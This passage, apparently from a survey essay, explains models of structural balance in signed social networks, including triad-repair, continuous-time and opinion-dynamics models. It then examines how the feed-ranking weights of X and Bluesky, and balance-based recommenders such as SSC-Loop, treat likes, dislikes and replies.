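The discussion so far has treated tastes as fixed, but physicists have also built models in which people's opinions change along with their ties. In these models, shared attributes can either prevent balance or produce it, depending on how people adjust their opinions and ties.

*Homophily based on few attributes can impede structural balance* (Górski, Bochenina and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which everyone is tied to everyone else and has a set of random yes-or-no attributes. Two people are friends if they match on more than half of these attributes. At each step the model picks a triad, and if it is unbalanced, one of its members changes one attribute to move a tie towards the sign that would balance the triad. The change also shifts that person's ties to everyone outside the triad, and some of those ties change sign by accident.

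In large groups, these accidents overwhelm the repairs unless the number of attributes grows at least as fast as the square of the number of people. Below that rate, half of the ties stay positive and half of the triads stay balanced, however strongly people prefer reconciliation. For a thousand people, the threshold is roughly 640,000 attributes. Above it, a group that prefers reconciliation ends up with only positive ties rather than splitting in two.

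Pham and colleagues reached the opposite result with a different rule. In their model, people change one opinion at a time, without considering triads, and tend to keep changes that bring them closer to their friends and further from their enemies. With many random opinions, about half of the triads are balanced at the start, but nearly all become balanced if people respond strongly enough to their friends and enemies. A likely reason is that as friends' opinions converge and enemies' opinions move apart, many separate opinions begin to behave like a single opinion.

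They compared the model with Pardus, an online game in which players name their friends and enemies. They kept the real pattern of who was tied to whom among 4,232 players, gave each player nine random opinions and let the model run. The figures below are the number of standard deviations by which each kind of triad exceeds or falls short of its count after shuffling the signs:

| Ties in the triad | Pardus | Model |
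|---|---|---|
| Three positive | 71 | 52 |
| One positive, two negative | 47 | 46 |
| Two positive, one negative | −112 | −99 |
| Three negative | −5 | −8 |

The match is close, but Pham and colleagues chose the model's two main settings to fit these four numbers and did not know the players' real opinions. The comparison makes it plausible that the players never thought about triads, but does not establish it. Galesic, Olsson and colleagues (2025) support the same possibility in *Experimental evidence confirms that triadic social balance can be achieved*. They studied 480 people interacting in groups and found that triads can become balanced even if people attend only to their direct relationships.

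Triads may still matter in some settings. *Balanced and fragmented phases in societies with homophily and social balance* (2020) describes a model in which people consider both their similarity to others and a share of their triads. If that share is large enough, a society can settle into a balanced but fragmented state regardless of the number of attributes.

The number of dimensions also matters in data on real opinions. *Multidimensional attributes expose Heider balance dynamics to measurements* (Linczuk, Górski and colleagues, 2023) followed 108 students at the University of Notre Dame over six terms. It treated two students as tied if they had called or messaged each other, and set the sign of the tie by comparing their answers on eight topics, including abortion, the death penalty and marijuana. When a single topic set the signs, most triads were balanced, but no more than random opinions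 would produce. When all eight topics were combined, there were more balanced triads than in any of three random models.

Linczuk and colleagues attribute the excess to people adjusting to their triads, but shared attributes could also explain it. Two of the random models gave students new opinions regardless of whom they talked to, which breaks up groups of like-minded friends. The third kept the proportion of friendly ties but shuffled the signs, which removes the geometric limits on how opinions can fit together. None of the three preserved both the groups and the limits, so students who talked to people like themselves might have produced the same pattern.

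### What a vote leaves out

All of this assumes that votes are evidence of how two people regard each other. The most common entry in any vote table is a blank, which is hard to interpret. Diaz-Diaz and colleagues distinguish pairs who have interacted without leaning either way from pairs who never had the chance to interact. On a large platform the recommender largely determines who gets that chance, so if Ana has never voted on Carla's posts, she may be indifferent, may be deliberately avoiding Carla, or may never have been shown the posts.

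Missing ratings are especially troublesome when ties are inferred from agreement, because most pairs of users have rated no products in common. In data that Tang and colleagues collected from the review site Epinions, 18,210 users had rated 41,089 products, but fewer than one in a thousand of the possible ratings existed, or about 35 per user. If all products were equally popular, only about one pair of users in 34 would have even one product in common. Popular products make overlap more likely, but agreement about them reveals the least.

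Where votes do exist, researchers must still choose how to turn them into a sign. Suppose Ana has given Ben four upvotes and one downvote, and he has never voted on her posts. The direct formula gives +3, a friendly tie. Diaz-Diaz and colleagues describe a Twitter study that counted a relationship as positive only if it had at most one negative interaction for every five positive ones, a test this pair would fail. They also describe a Bayesian method that starts from the site's usual mix of positive and negative votes, updates it with the pair's own record, and assigns a sign only when the evidence clearly favours one. Five votes might not be enough for that.

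This example also shows that votes go in only one direction. The direct formula treats the tie as mutual even though Ben has done nothing. It can also hide a conflict. If Ana downvotes ten of Carla's posts while Carla upvotes eleven of Ana's, the sum is +1 and the pair count as friends. If votes are anonymous, Carla may not know that Ana dislikes her posts, and Ben may not know about the quarrel, so neither would have a reason to feel Heider's tension.

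Likes and dislikes differ from ties between people mainly because they rate posts rather than the people who wrote them. Someone may downvote a friend's bad joke or upvote a rival's useful correction. Even a label attached to a person can mean less than it seems to. Users of the technology site Slashdot could mark one another as friends or foes, but according to Diaz-Diaz and colleagues, a foe was someone whose comments the user found uninteresting.

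Disagreement also differs from hostility. Tang and colleagues compared each user on Epinions and Slashdot with three groups of equal size: people the user had marked positively, people the user had marked negatively, and people with no link to the user. On Epinions, a user had rated an average of 6.5 products in common with the first group, 2.1 with the second and 1.2 with the third. On both sites, similarity scores were also highest for the first group and lowest for the third. The second group probably scored above the third because people have to visit the same parts of a site to fall out. These measures capture shared interests better than agreement, since the ratings ran from 1 to 5 and similarity could not go below zero. Still, a researcher who treated low similarity as hostility would class strangers as worse enemies than the people users had marked negatively.

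Many of these objections weaken when the same two people vote on each other repeatedly. One downvote may be about a joke, but twenty downvotes and no upvotes are hard to explain by the quality of individual posts. Candellone and colleagues studied pairs of Menéame users who had each voted on the other at least three times. When one person's votes on the other were almost all downvotes, the reverse was also true in 96 per cent of cases on the war in Ukraine and 77 per cent on Spanish politics. However, these mutually negative pairs made up only about 4 and 2 per cent of the pairs examined, respectively. Diaz-Diaz and colleagues also report that data from the 2016 American National Election Study support a model in which people's feelings towards others depend on how similar their political opinions are.

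Repeated downvotes are therefore a reasonable sign of hostility between two users, and much better evidence than a single vote or no vote. But the hostility may not be personal. If Ana and Carla hold opposite views and post about little else, each will consistently downvote the other even if neither has noticed the other's name. A stricter test would compare Ana's votes on Carla's posts with her votes on similar posts by other people. If she treats them alike, she objects to the opinion rather than to Carla, and a change in her relationship with Ben would give her no reason to vote differently.

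## What would push a network towards balance

The argument's second premise is that networks of likes and dislikes move towards balance. To test it, suppose that votes do reflect personal feelings, so that Ana dislikes Carla herself and not just her opinions. According to Vaccario and colleagues, almost all models of how ties might become balanced build on two papers published in 2005. In one, all ties strengthen or weaken gradually, and in the other, one tie at a time changes sign.

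### The weakest tie gives way

The gradual model comes from Kułakowski, Gawroński and Gronek, in *The Heider balance*. It gives the tie between persons *i* and *j* a number, *x<sub>ij</sub>*, which is positive for friendship, negative for hostility, and further from zero for stronger feelings. The tie changes at the rate

d*x<sub>ij</sub>*/d*t* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *x<sub>ik</sub>* *x<sub>kj</sub>*

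Each third person *k* adds one term to the sum. If *i* and *j* both like *k*, or both dislike *k*, the term is positive and makes the tie between them friendlier. If they disagree about *k*, the term is negative and makes the tie more hostile.

Suppose the tie between Ana and Ben is +0.6, the one between Ben and Carla is +0.2, and the one between Ana and Carla is −0.4. Ben and Carla's friendship weakens at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because they disagree about Ana. Ana and Ben's friendship also weakens, at a rate of 0.08, and the hostility between Ana and Carla weakens at a rate of 0.12. All three ties are moving towards zero, and the outcome depends on which reaches it first.

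With three people, the weakest tie always changes sign. The square of each tie changes at a rate of twice the product of all three ties. That product is negative in an unbalanced triad, so the three squares shrink at the same rate and the smallest reaches zero first. The other two ties are still nonzero, and they push the weakest one past zero. The triad is then balanced, and all three ties grow stronger. In this case Ben turns against Carla. If the quarrel between Ana and Carla had started at −0.1, it would have been the weakest tie, and all three would have ended up friends.

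Kułakowski and colleagues had no proof for larger groups, so they simulated groups of up to 500 people, with ties starting at random between −0.5 and +0.5. Every group they tried became balanced. Larger groups did so faster, because each pair has more third parties influencing its tie. A group four times as large took about half as long. The equation lets feelings grow without limit. They thought this unrealistic, since "we prefer to be considered as civilized people", and added a cap, which didn't change the time needed to reach balance.

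### Why the group splits where it does

Marvel, Kleinberg and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of a Continuous-time Model of Structural Balance*, solved the equation exactly. They also gave each person a tie to themselves, which one can read as self-confidence. If *X* is the table (matrix) of all the ties, the model becomes

d*X*/d*t* = *X*<sup>2</sup>, with the solution *X*(*t*) = *X*(0)[*I* − *tX*(0)]<sup>−1</sup>

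where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the three users' ties to themselves start at zero, the solution gives:

| Time | Ana–Ben | Ben–Carla | Ana–Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | +0.64 | +0.09 | −0.39 |
| 0.83 | +0.80 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1 | +0.97 | −0.07 | −0.52 |
| 1.5 | +7.5 | −2.5 | −3.4 |

The same equation for a single number, d*x*/d*t* = *x*<sup>2</sup>, explains this behaviour. Starting from a positive value λ, the number grows as λ/(1 − λ*t*) and becomes infinite at time 1/λ, so a larger starting value gets there sooner. A table of mutual ties is a sum of patterns, called eigenvectors. Each pattern assigns a number to every person and has a strength, called its eigenvalue. As the ties change, the patterns stay the same and the strength of each one follows the single-number equation. The pattern that starts out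 strongest therefore reaches infinite strength first and dominates the others.

At that stage, the tie between two people is proportional to the product of their numbers in the leading pattern. Two people are friends if their numbers have the same sign and enemies if the signs differ, which produces the camps that the balance theorem describes. For the three users, the leading eigenvalue is about 0.64, and the numbers in its pattern are 0.74 for Ana, 0.61 for Ben and −0.27 for Carla. The ties become infinite at time 1/0.64, or about 1.56. Infinite ties have no social meaning, but their signs settle well before then.

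### One camp or two

The model can end in general friendship or in two camps. Suppose the ties in a group of *n* people vary randomly around an average μ, with standard deviation σ. One possible pattern, general goodwill, gives everyone the same number. If μ is positive, this pattern's strength is about μ*n*, because small amounts of friendliness from many people add up. Random differences between ties partly cancel, so the strongest pattern they produce has a strength of only about 2σ√*n*.

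If the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, goodwill has a strength of 10 in a group of 100, compared with 20 for the random differences. In a group of 10,000, the strengths are 1,000 and 200. So in a large enough group, even slight goodwill on average leads to a single camp.

If the average is zero, there is no goodwill to amplify, so each person is equally likely to land on either side and the camps are about the same size. If the average is negative, the goodwill pattern has a negative strength and dies away, and every remaining pattern has people on both sides. Marvel and colleagues proved that a negative average produces two camps when σ is less than half the size of μ. Their simulations suggest that these camps are also about the same size.

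If most reactions are likes and friendliness is spread at random, this result predicts the opposite of polarisation. When friendliness is not spread at random, a network can split even though its average tie is positive, as the three users do with an average of +0.13. The same can happen in a large network. Suppose two equal groups have ties averaging +0.5 inside each group and −0.3 between them. The overall average is about +0.1, but goodwill has a strength of only 0.1*n*, while the pattern that sets one group against the other has a strength of 0.4*n*. If ties between the groups averaged +0.1 instead, goodwill would be stronger, at 0.3*n* to 0.2*n*. With two equal groups, the model amplifies whatever feeling already exists between them, but it does not explain how they became hostile.

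Marvel and colleagues tested the model on two real splits. One was in a karate club that broke in two while the anthropologist Wayne Zachary was studying it. Zachary had counted the settings outside the club in which each pair of members met. Marvel and colleagues subtracted 0.58 from every count, which made pairs with no shared setting mildly hostile, and the model then placed 33 of the 34 members correctly. They chose 0.58 because it was the smallest shift that gave this result, so the accuracy is partly due to that choice. The other test used 1939 data on 17 countries, and the model put all but Denmark and Portugal on the correct side in the Second World War.

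Both tests start from a group that is known to have split. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) points out that the model has no resting state, so it can predict the sides in a war but not what starts it or how peace returns. It adds a pull towards each pair's usual relationship, which makes a lasting peace possible. In the modified model, conflict breaks out when countries become sensitive enough to third-party ties. According to Vaccario and colleagues, peace returns only after sensitivity falls below the level at which the conflict began, so a split can outlast its cause.

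### Repairing one triad at a time

*Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks*, by Antal, Krapivsky and Redner, presents the second model from 2005. Everyone knows everyone, and each tie is either friendly or hostile. At each step, the model picks a triad at random and changes one tie if the triad is unbalanced. If all three ties are hostile, one becomes friendly. If only one is hostile, it becomes friendly with probability *p*, and otherwise one of the two friendships breaks. For example, if Ben is friends with Ana and Carla, who are hostile to each other, *p* is the chance that Ana and Carla make up rather than Ben falling out with one of them.

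Each repair can unbalance other triads that contain the same tie, so the repairs may go on for a very long time. Whether they do depends on whether *p* is above or below one half.

At *p* = 1/2, triads with one hostile tie create and destroy friendships equally often. Triads with three hostile ties can only create them, so on average friendship spreads until nobody is hostile. Below one half, the broken friendships offset these gains, and the share of friendly ties settles at

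ρ = 1/(1 + √(3(1 − 2*p*)))

If *p* is 1/3, each tie in an unbalanced triad is equally likely to change. Half of all ties are then friendly and half of all triads are balanced, as they would be if coin tosses had decided the signs. Even at *p* = 0.45, when 65 per cent of ties are friendly, only about 51 per cent of triads are balanced.

A finite group eventually escapes this state through a lucky run of repairs, and in Antal and colleagues' simulations it then formed two hostile camps. But the expected wait grows like exp(*N*<sup>2</sup>), where *N* is the number of people. If a group of ten took a million units of time, a group of twenty would take about 10<sup>24</sup>. Above one half, the wait grows only with the logarithm of *N*, and the group becomes a single friendly camp. In this model, therefore, a large network may soon become friendly throughout, but it will practically never split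 into two camps.

In this model, Ben can repair the tie between Ana and Carla, but a voter on a website can't do that with his own votes. Vaccario and colleagues describe a version in which the model first chooses the person who feels the strain, and that person can change only their own ties. In a triad with one quarrel, this is Ben a third of the time, and he has to break a friendship. The rest of the time it is Ana or Carla, who makes up with probability *p* and otherwise breaks with Ben. Friendships gained and lost are equal when 2*p*/3 = 1/3 + 2(1 − *p*)/3, which gives *p* = 3/4, so general friendship is harder to reach when nobody can repair a tie between two other people.

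### Stuck, noisy and sparse networks

Antal and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that lets a tie change only if the total number of unbalanced triads doesn't rise. Large groups then become balanced quickly. They form two nearly equal camps if fewer than about 40 per cent of ties are friendly at the start, and a single camp if more than about 65 per cent are.

The careful rule can also get stuck in a jammed state, where the network is unbalanced but changing any one relationship would increase the number of unbalanced triads. The simplest example has nine people in three camps of three, friendly within each camp and hostile between camps. Of the 84 triads, the 27 with one person from each camp are unbalanced. If two people from different camps become friends, they balance the three triads they form with members of the third camp but unbalance the four they form with their own friends.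 The number of unbalanced triads would rise to 28, so the rule forbids the change.

In this case a single exception would be enough to break the deadlock. If the pair made up anyway, and one of them then made up with a second member of the other's camp, the total would return to 27, and making up with the third member would bring it down to 24. Some randomness can therefore help a network reach balance. Jammed states greatly outnumber balanced ones in large groups, but simulations from random starts rarely end in them unless nearly all ties are hostile at first. Because of jammed states, a process built on structural balance can also leave three camps in place, as weak balance would allow.

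Too much randomness has the opposite effect. In a model that Vaccario and colleagues describe, third parties together influence whether a tie is friendly or hostile, and a noise setting determines how often the tie goes against that influence. As noise increases in a friendly group, the share of friendly ties falls to about 90 per cent, then drops abruptly to about half. Two camps form from a random start only when noise is much lower than the level that causes this drop. So at noise levels in between, camps don't form from a random start, but a group that starts friendly stays friendly.

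These results are for groups in which everyone knows everyone. In a network where each possible tie exists with probability *q*, the noise that a friendly group of a given size can withstand is proportional to *q*<sup>2</sup>, because a tie belongs to a triad only if two other ties exist. If one in a hundred possible ties exists, the group can withstand a ten-thousandth of the noise that a fully connected group can. On a triangular grid, where each tie belongs to two triads, any noise prevents lasting balance. Large platforms are sparse, so the push towards balance is probably weak outside tight clusters of users.

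### Fixed ties and moving opinions

So far only the ties have changed. In a model by the control theorist Claudio Altafini, the ties are fixed and people's opinions move. Wang, Luo and Gao, in *Co-evolution of Opinion and Social Tie Dynamics Towards Structural Balance*, describe it as a standard model of social influence that also allows negative influence. People drift towards their friends' opinions and towards the opposite of their enemies' opinions. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s opinion, *a<sub>ij</sub>* the strength of a tie and *s<sub>ij</sub>* its sign,

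d*v<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>*(*s<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>* − *v<sub>i</sub>*)

If the ties are balanced, reversing the sign of every opinion in one camp turns the process into ordinary averaging, in which connected people end up agreeing. Restoring the original signs then leaves the two camps at opposite values of equal size. If the ties are unbalanced, some cycle requires a person to hold both an opinion and its opposite. Only zero is its own opposite, so everyone in that connected part of the network ends up neutral.

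Suppose the three users are in the camps they formed earlier, Ana and Ben against Carla, and all their ties are equally strong. On some question, their opinions start at 0.9 for Ana, 0.3 for Ben and 0.6 for Carla, so all three are on the same side. Reversing Carla's sign and averaging gives (0.9 + 0.3 − 0.6)/3 = 0.2, so Ana and Ben settle at +0.2 and Carla at −0.2. Hostility has created a disagreement, but the camps end up only 0.4 apart, whereas Ana and Ben began 0.6 apart. In this model, structural polarisation determines who disagrees with whom, but not how far apart their opinions are.

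In the model by Wang and colleagues, opinions and ties change together. Each person's opinion responds to the others as in Altafini's model, but without the pull back towards the middle. Each tie becomes friendlier when two people agree and more hostile when they disagree. From almost any starting point, either the ties become balanced or all the opinions fade to zero. As in the model by Pham and colleagues, nobody needs to know about conflicts between other people.

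### The number of contacts

Several models suggest that polarisation depends on how many people each person deals with. One, which Vaccario and colleagues attribute to Goto and others, adds forgetting to the gradual model, so that ties fade towards zero at a rate β unless third parties sustain them. Camps form only if the leading pattern grows faster than ties fade. In a group with no friendly or hostile bias at the start, the pattern's strength is about 2σ√*N*, so the group drifts into indifference if it has fewer than (β/2σ)<sup>2</sup> members and splits into two camps if it has more. With β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the critical size is 100.

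A model that Thurner and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2025 links more social contacts to more polarisation. According to Vaccario and colleagues, it extends the model by Pham and colleagues, in which people adjust their yes-or-no opinions towards friends and away from enemies. The strength of a tie is the share of questions two people agree on minus the share they disagree on, and the measure of polarisation is the variance of these strengths.

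That variance is zero if everyone agrees about everything, and close to 1 if two large, equal camps disagree about everything. It doesn't show how many camps there are. Three equal camps, each pair of which disagrees on two thirds of the questions, give a variance of about 0.4, and so do two equal camps that disagree on 63 per cent of them. A rise in this measure is therefore evidence of stronger division, but not of the two-camp division in the balance theorem.

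The effect of extra contacts also depends on whether they know one another. In the model with forgetting, everyone in the group knows everyone else, so each newcomer forms a triad with every existing pair. But someone who follows a hundred new accounts whose owners have never met gains very few triads.

### Which conditions hold online

The models that work through triads all depend on people knowing how their contacts get on with third parties, being bothered by inconsistency, and responding by changing a friendly tie to a hostile one or the reverse.

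The first condition often fails for votes, because many sites keep them anonymous and Bluesky keeps dislikes private. Ana can see from the score on Carla's comment how many people disliked it, but not whether she trusts them. Arguments in public replies are easier to follow, but only for people who come across them. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model in which people act on their own picture of the network and tell others about the changes they make. In their model, everyone can end up believing that the network is balanced when it isn't. In another model, people who see how one person treats another revise their opinion of the person who acted. Neighbours who share triads with the changed tie but did not see the exchange tend to push the network away from balance.

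When feelings can be one-sided, balance also depends on whose opinions Ana uses to judge Carla. She could go by what others think of Carla or by what Carla thinks of others. Vaccario and colleagues report that judging people by their opinions of others generally leads to balance, while judging them by others' opinions of them generally doesn't unless people also tend to return each other's feelings. Ana can see some of Carla's opinions of others in her public replies, and vote totals give a crude measure of what others think of Carla.

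As for the second condition, Ben may not care that two strangers whose comments he enjoys dislike each other. Even if he does, more discomfort doesn't always produce more balance. In one model, people act only when too few of their triads are balanced. Making them less tolerant of imbalance sometimes reduced both the share of friendly ties and the share of balanced triads, probably because fixing one triad disturbed others.

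The third condition is the least realistic online. If Ana mutes Carla, the hostile tie can disappear while Ben keeps both friendships. He might also leave the discussion or ignore the quarrel. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model in which people delete ties at random when too many of the triads around them are unbalanced. If enough new ties are friendly, given how much imbalance people tolerate, the network becomes dense. Otherwise, waves of deletions keep breaking it up. In a small forum where the same people argue in public every day, leaving is hard and quarrels are hard to miss, so users may well take sides. On a large site, many users can avoid doing so.

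None of these models includes a recommender, but a feed could affect the first condition directly. If it shows Ben Ana and Carla's angry replies to each other, he learns about a quarrel he might otherwise have missed.

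## How ranking systems use likes, dislikes and replies

Whether a recommender pushes a network towards balance depends partly on how it uses positive and negative reactions. The most detailed public evidence comes from X. In January 2026 the company published the code for its For You feed, but left out the weight given to each reaction. It added the weights on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026).

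### X's scoring formula

To fill a feed, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, ranks them and shows 35. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, explains the ranking. For each candidate, a model makes about sixty predictions about one particular viewer, such as the probability that this viewer will like the post, reply to it or block its author. X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

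*score* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *w<sub>a</sub>* *p<sub>a</sub>*

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the predicted probability that the viewer will take action *a*, and *w<sub>a</sub>* is the weight of that action. The August code contained these weights, among others:

| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy a link to the post | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
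| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The trade publication Social Media Today lists the same four penalties in rounded form. X revises the numbers often. By about the start of December 2026, it had raised the penalty for "not interested" four times, to 55.72, and the weight of a like to 0.708. The other three penalties had not changed.

The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of a reaction and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has received. Many people therefore erred when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. If the model gives a one in 100,000 chance that Ana will report a post, the post's score for her falls by about 0.002. A 20 per cent chance that she will like it adds 0.1. The penalties are large partly because negative reactions are rare and would hardly affect the ranking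 if their weights were small.

The basic design dates from when X was still Twitter. The formula that the company released in 2023 already gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27. A reply therefore had 54 times the weight of a like, compared with ten times in August 2026.

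### Angry replies

Suppose X is choosing between a post by Carla that will anger Ana and one by Finn that she may well like. With invented probabilities and the August weights, the two posts score as follows:

| Ana's reaction | Weight | Carla's post: probability | Carla's post: points | Finn's post: probability | Finn's post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
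| Reply | 5 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.005 | −0.216 | 0.001 | −0.043 |
| Block | −31.2 | 0.002 | −0.062 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 0.23 | | 0.11 |

Carla's post ranks higher, although Ana is twenty times as likely to like Finn's. The formula has a single term for replies, so an insulting reply counts as much as a complimentary one. It therefore doesn't capture whether Ana's feeling towards Carla is positive or negative, unless that also shows up in another reaction.

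Dislike is most likely to show up through the "not interested" button. If the chance that Ana presses it doubles to 0.01, the score of Carla's post falls to about 0.01. With the August weights, each percentage-point increase in the chance of pressing "not interested" cancels an 8.6-point increase in the chance of replying. A user who argues constantly but never presses the button therefore gives the model plenty of evidence for ranking hostile posts highly and very little against it.

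X's later revisions reduce the advantage a post gets from angry replies. With the December weights for likes and "not interested", Carla's post still scores higher, but only by 0.17 to 0.14, and doubling the chance of "not interested" takes its score below zero. X has also begun to label posts written to attract replies. Its code describes a rule under which predicted replies to such posts don't count, though it is unclear whether the rule is in force. The rule wouldn't affect an ordinary post that Ana hates, because it targets only posts written to attract replies.

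X makes several adjustments after adding up the score. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. If Ana doesn't follow Carla, the score of Carla's post drops to 0.17, which is still higher than Finn's. X also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, the second to 62.5 per cent of its original score and the third to 43.75 per cent. If Ana does follow Carla, a third post with the same predictions would score 0.10, just below Finn's. This reduction gives the feed some protection against filling up with one opponent's posts.

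A bonus for people who follow each other can have the opposite effect. It raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for their original posts. X evidently intends this to encourage conversation between friends, but colleagues and political rivals also follow each other. If Ana and Carla followed each other, Carla's post would score 1.73 instead of 0.23.

The formula can keep a quarrel going, but it applies to one viewer and one post at a time and does not account for whether Ben gets on with both women. Any push towards balance would have to come from the users. In the gradual model from the previous section, a mild quarrel between Ana and Carla ended in friendship, while a stronger one turned Ben against Carla. A feed that gave the two women more occasions to argue could therefore cause a split where they would otherwise have reconciled, if Ben knew about the quarrel and cared.

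*X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reports that X began prioritising replies from people the reader follows in July 2026. If Ben follows Ana and opens Carla's post, Ana's angry reply is now more likely to be near the top, so he is more likely to know about it. He is less likely to see it in his main feed, where X applies the 0.75 multiplier to replies even when they come from people he follows.

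### Explicit dislikes

An explicit dislike reduces contact. PPC Land reports that once Ana mutes or blocks Carla, X removes Carla's posts from Ana's feed before scoring begins. If Ana only marks a post "not interested", the model can learn to predict the same reaction to similar posts, which lowers their scores.

When the expected negative reactions to a post outweigh the positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a better balance of reactions. Thousands of candidates compete for 35 places, so a post in that band will rarely appear, and the ranking has no harsher penalty than not showing a post.

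A signed network distinguishes between hostility and the absence of a tie, but a feed treats them much the same. The system records Ana's dislike of Carla as a negative signal and responds by keeping the two out of contact. If a researcher rebuilt the network a year later from that year's votes, the pair might have no tie. As in the six-user example, losing hostile ties can balance a network without creating camps.

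All of this depends on the platform giving real weight to dislikes. TikTok's feed relies heavily on indirect evidence such as viewing time. According to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), some users complain that pressing "not interested" changes little. If they are right, a user who watches an infuriating video to the end may get more like it even after pressing the button.

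### Bluesky's private dislikes

So far, Ana's dislikes have changed only her own feed. The balance argument also requires them to affect how Ben relates to Carla. They can do this indirectly on any platform that trains one model on everybody's reactions, because the model uses what it learns from Ana to make predictions about people like her. The social network Bluesky has proposed a more direct way.

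Bluesky's *Progress Update* (October 2025) announced a test of a private "dislike" button. The company was also developing a map of "social neighborhoods", the people a user already interacts with or would probably enjoy knowing. A dislike would mainly affect the feed of the person who gave it, but would also affect the feeds of others in their neighbourhood to some extent. It might also rank replies lower. Engadget's *Bluesky experiments with dislikes and 'social proximity' to improve conversations* reports that this could include replies in the threads of other people in the neighbourhood.

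Suppose Ben is on good terms with both Ana and Carla, and Ana dislikes several of Carla's replies. If Ana and Ben are neighbours, Bluesky might show Ben those replies further down the page. It would be using Ana's taste as weak evidence of Ben's. Balance theory similarly predicts that friends will agree about other people. But Ben can't see Ana's dislikes, so he feels no tension and has no reason to turn against Carla, though he hears less from her.

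Small effects of this kind could add up, and a friendship could lapse without either friend having done anything. If twenty of Ben's neighbours disliked Carla's replies, and each dislike reduced his chance of seeing a reply by 5 per cent, he would see about 36 per cent as many of her replies as before (0.95<sup>20</sup>). These figures are invented, because Bluesky described the effect on replies only as light.

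If this happened across the whole site, users would probably form neighbourhoods with friendly ties inside them and few ties between them. This would be a form of structural polarisation, but not the one in the balance theorem, because there could be any number of neighbourhoods, and people in one need not feel anything about people in another.

Much also depends on how Bluesky draws the map. The announcement doesn't explain whether the map distinguishes friendly exchanges from hostile ones. If it doesn't, Ana and Carla could be close neighbours because they quarrel every day, and Ana's dislikes would then help to order the replies that Carla sees. The map would lose the sign of their interactions, as X's reply term does.

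It isn't clear that the test led to a general release. *A complete guide to Bluesky* (Suder, 2024, last updated in August 2026) advises people to adjust the main recommended feed, Discover, with the menu options "Show more like this" and "Show less like this". Later that month Bluesky added a setting that keeps a user's own posts out of Discover, according to *Bluesky has a new setting to help you avoid accidentally going viral* (Bell, 2026). People who use it will meet fewer strangers, friendly or hostile, through the feed.

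According to Hongkiat's *X Just Added a Thumbs Down Button for Replies*, X has a similar button that is also private and should help move spam and other poor replies down the page. As on Bluesky, the privacy makes public pile-ons less likely.

### Recommenders that assume balance

Some recommenders don't need dislikes. Bluesky lets outside developers run their own feeds, and Willison (2026) describes one with about 72,000 users that recommends posts liked by people who like the same things as the reader. This resembles the rule that the friend of my friend is my friend. Such a system has no way to represent users with opposite tastes as enemies.

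Researchers have also built recommenders for sites such as Epinions, where users can mark other people as trusted or distrusted. TDRec and RecSSN (the latter from the paper by Tang and colleagues) describe each user's taste with a list of numbers, and make the lists more alike for people who trust each other and less alike for people who distrust each other. If each list contained only one number, two people who both distrusted Carla would tend to end up on the same side, because they would have only one direction in which to move away from her. With more numbers, they could move away in different directions.

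Wang, Chen and Song (2026), in *Signed-Graph Recommendation as Structural Consistency Maximization*, build balance in much more thoroughly. Their system, SSC-Loop, predicts how users will rate products. It keeps separate positive and negative information about each user and passes both along the ties of the network. Let *F* stand for averaging over a user's friends and *H* for averaging over the user's enemies. Leaving aside a third, neutral channel, each round of the calculation is

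*P*<sub>new</sub> = ½(*FP* + *HN*)

*N*<sub>new</sub> = ½(*HP* + *FN*)

where *P* is the positive information and *N* the negative. The term *HN* takes what an enemy holds as negative and adds it to the user's positive information. This is the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, written as algebra.

SSC-Loop also edits the network. It compares each recorded tie with the two people's tastes and deletes some of the ties that fit worst. For example, it might delete the friendship between Ben and Carla, who upvoted each other in an earlier example but disagreed about everybody else. It then looks for ties that seem to be missing and predicts whether each is friendly or hostile from how similar the two people's tastes are.

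Before it adds a tie, the system checks the people who are tied to both users. For each of these shared contacts, it multiplies the signs of the two ties. Let *p* be the number of contacts for whom the product is plus, and *q* the number for whom it is minus. For a proposed tie with sign *s* (+1 or −1), the system calculates

Δ = (*p* + *q*) − *s*(*p* − *q*)

Δ equals 2*q* for a friendly tie and 2*p* for a hostile one, which is twice the number of unbalanced triads the new tie would create. SSC-Loop accepts the tie only if Δ is zero or less. Since Δ can't be negative, a single contrary contact blocks the tie.

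In the original six-user network, Ben and Eva have never reacted to each other, and their only shared contact is David. Ben is hostile to David, and David is friendly with Eva, so *p* = 0 and *q* = 1. The check would reject a friendship between Ben and Eva but allow hostility between them, so the system could record them as enemies even if Ben had never read anything Eva wrote.

To save time, SSC-Loop looks for missing ties, even hostile ones, only among the people whose tastes are nearest to the user's. It therefore picks new enemies from the least similar members of that group and never considers people with truly opposite tastes.

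Wang, Chen and Song tested the system on 13.7 million Epinions ratings. They measured its typical error in predicting a rating between 1 and 5, using a measure that penalises large errors heavily (the root mean square error):

| System | Error on Epinions |
|---|---|
| SSC-Loop | 0.440 |
| SSC-Loop, editing the network only once | 0.454 |
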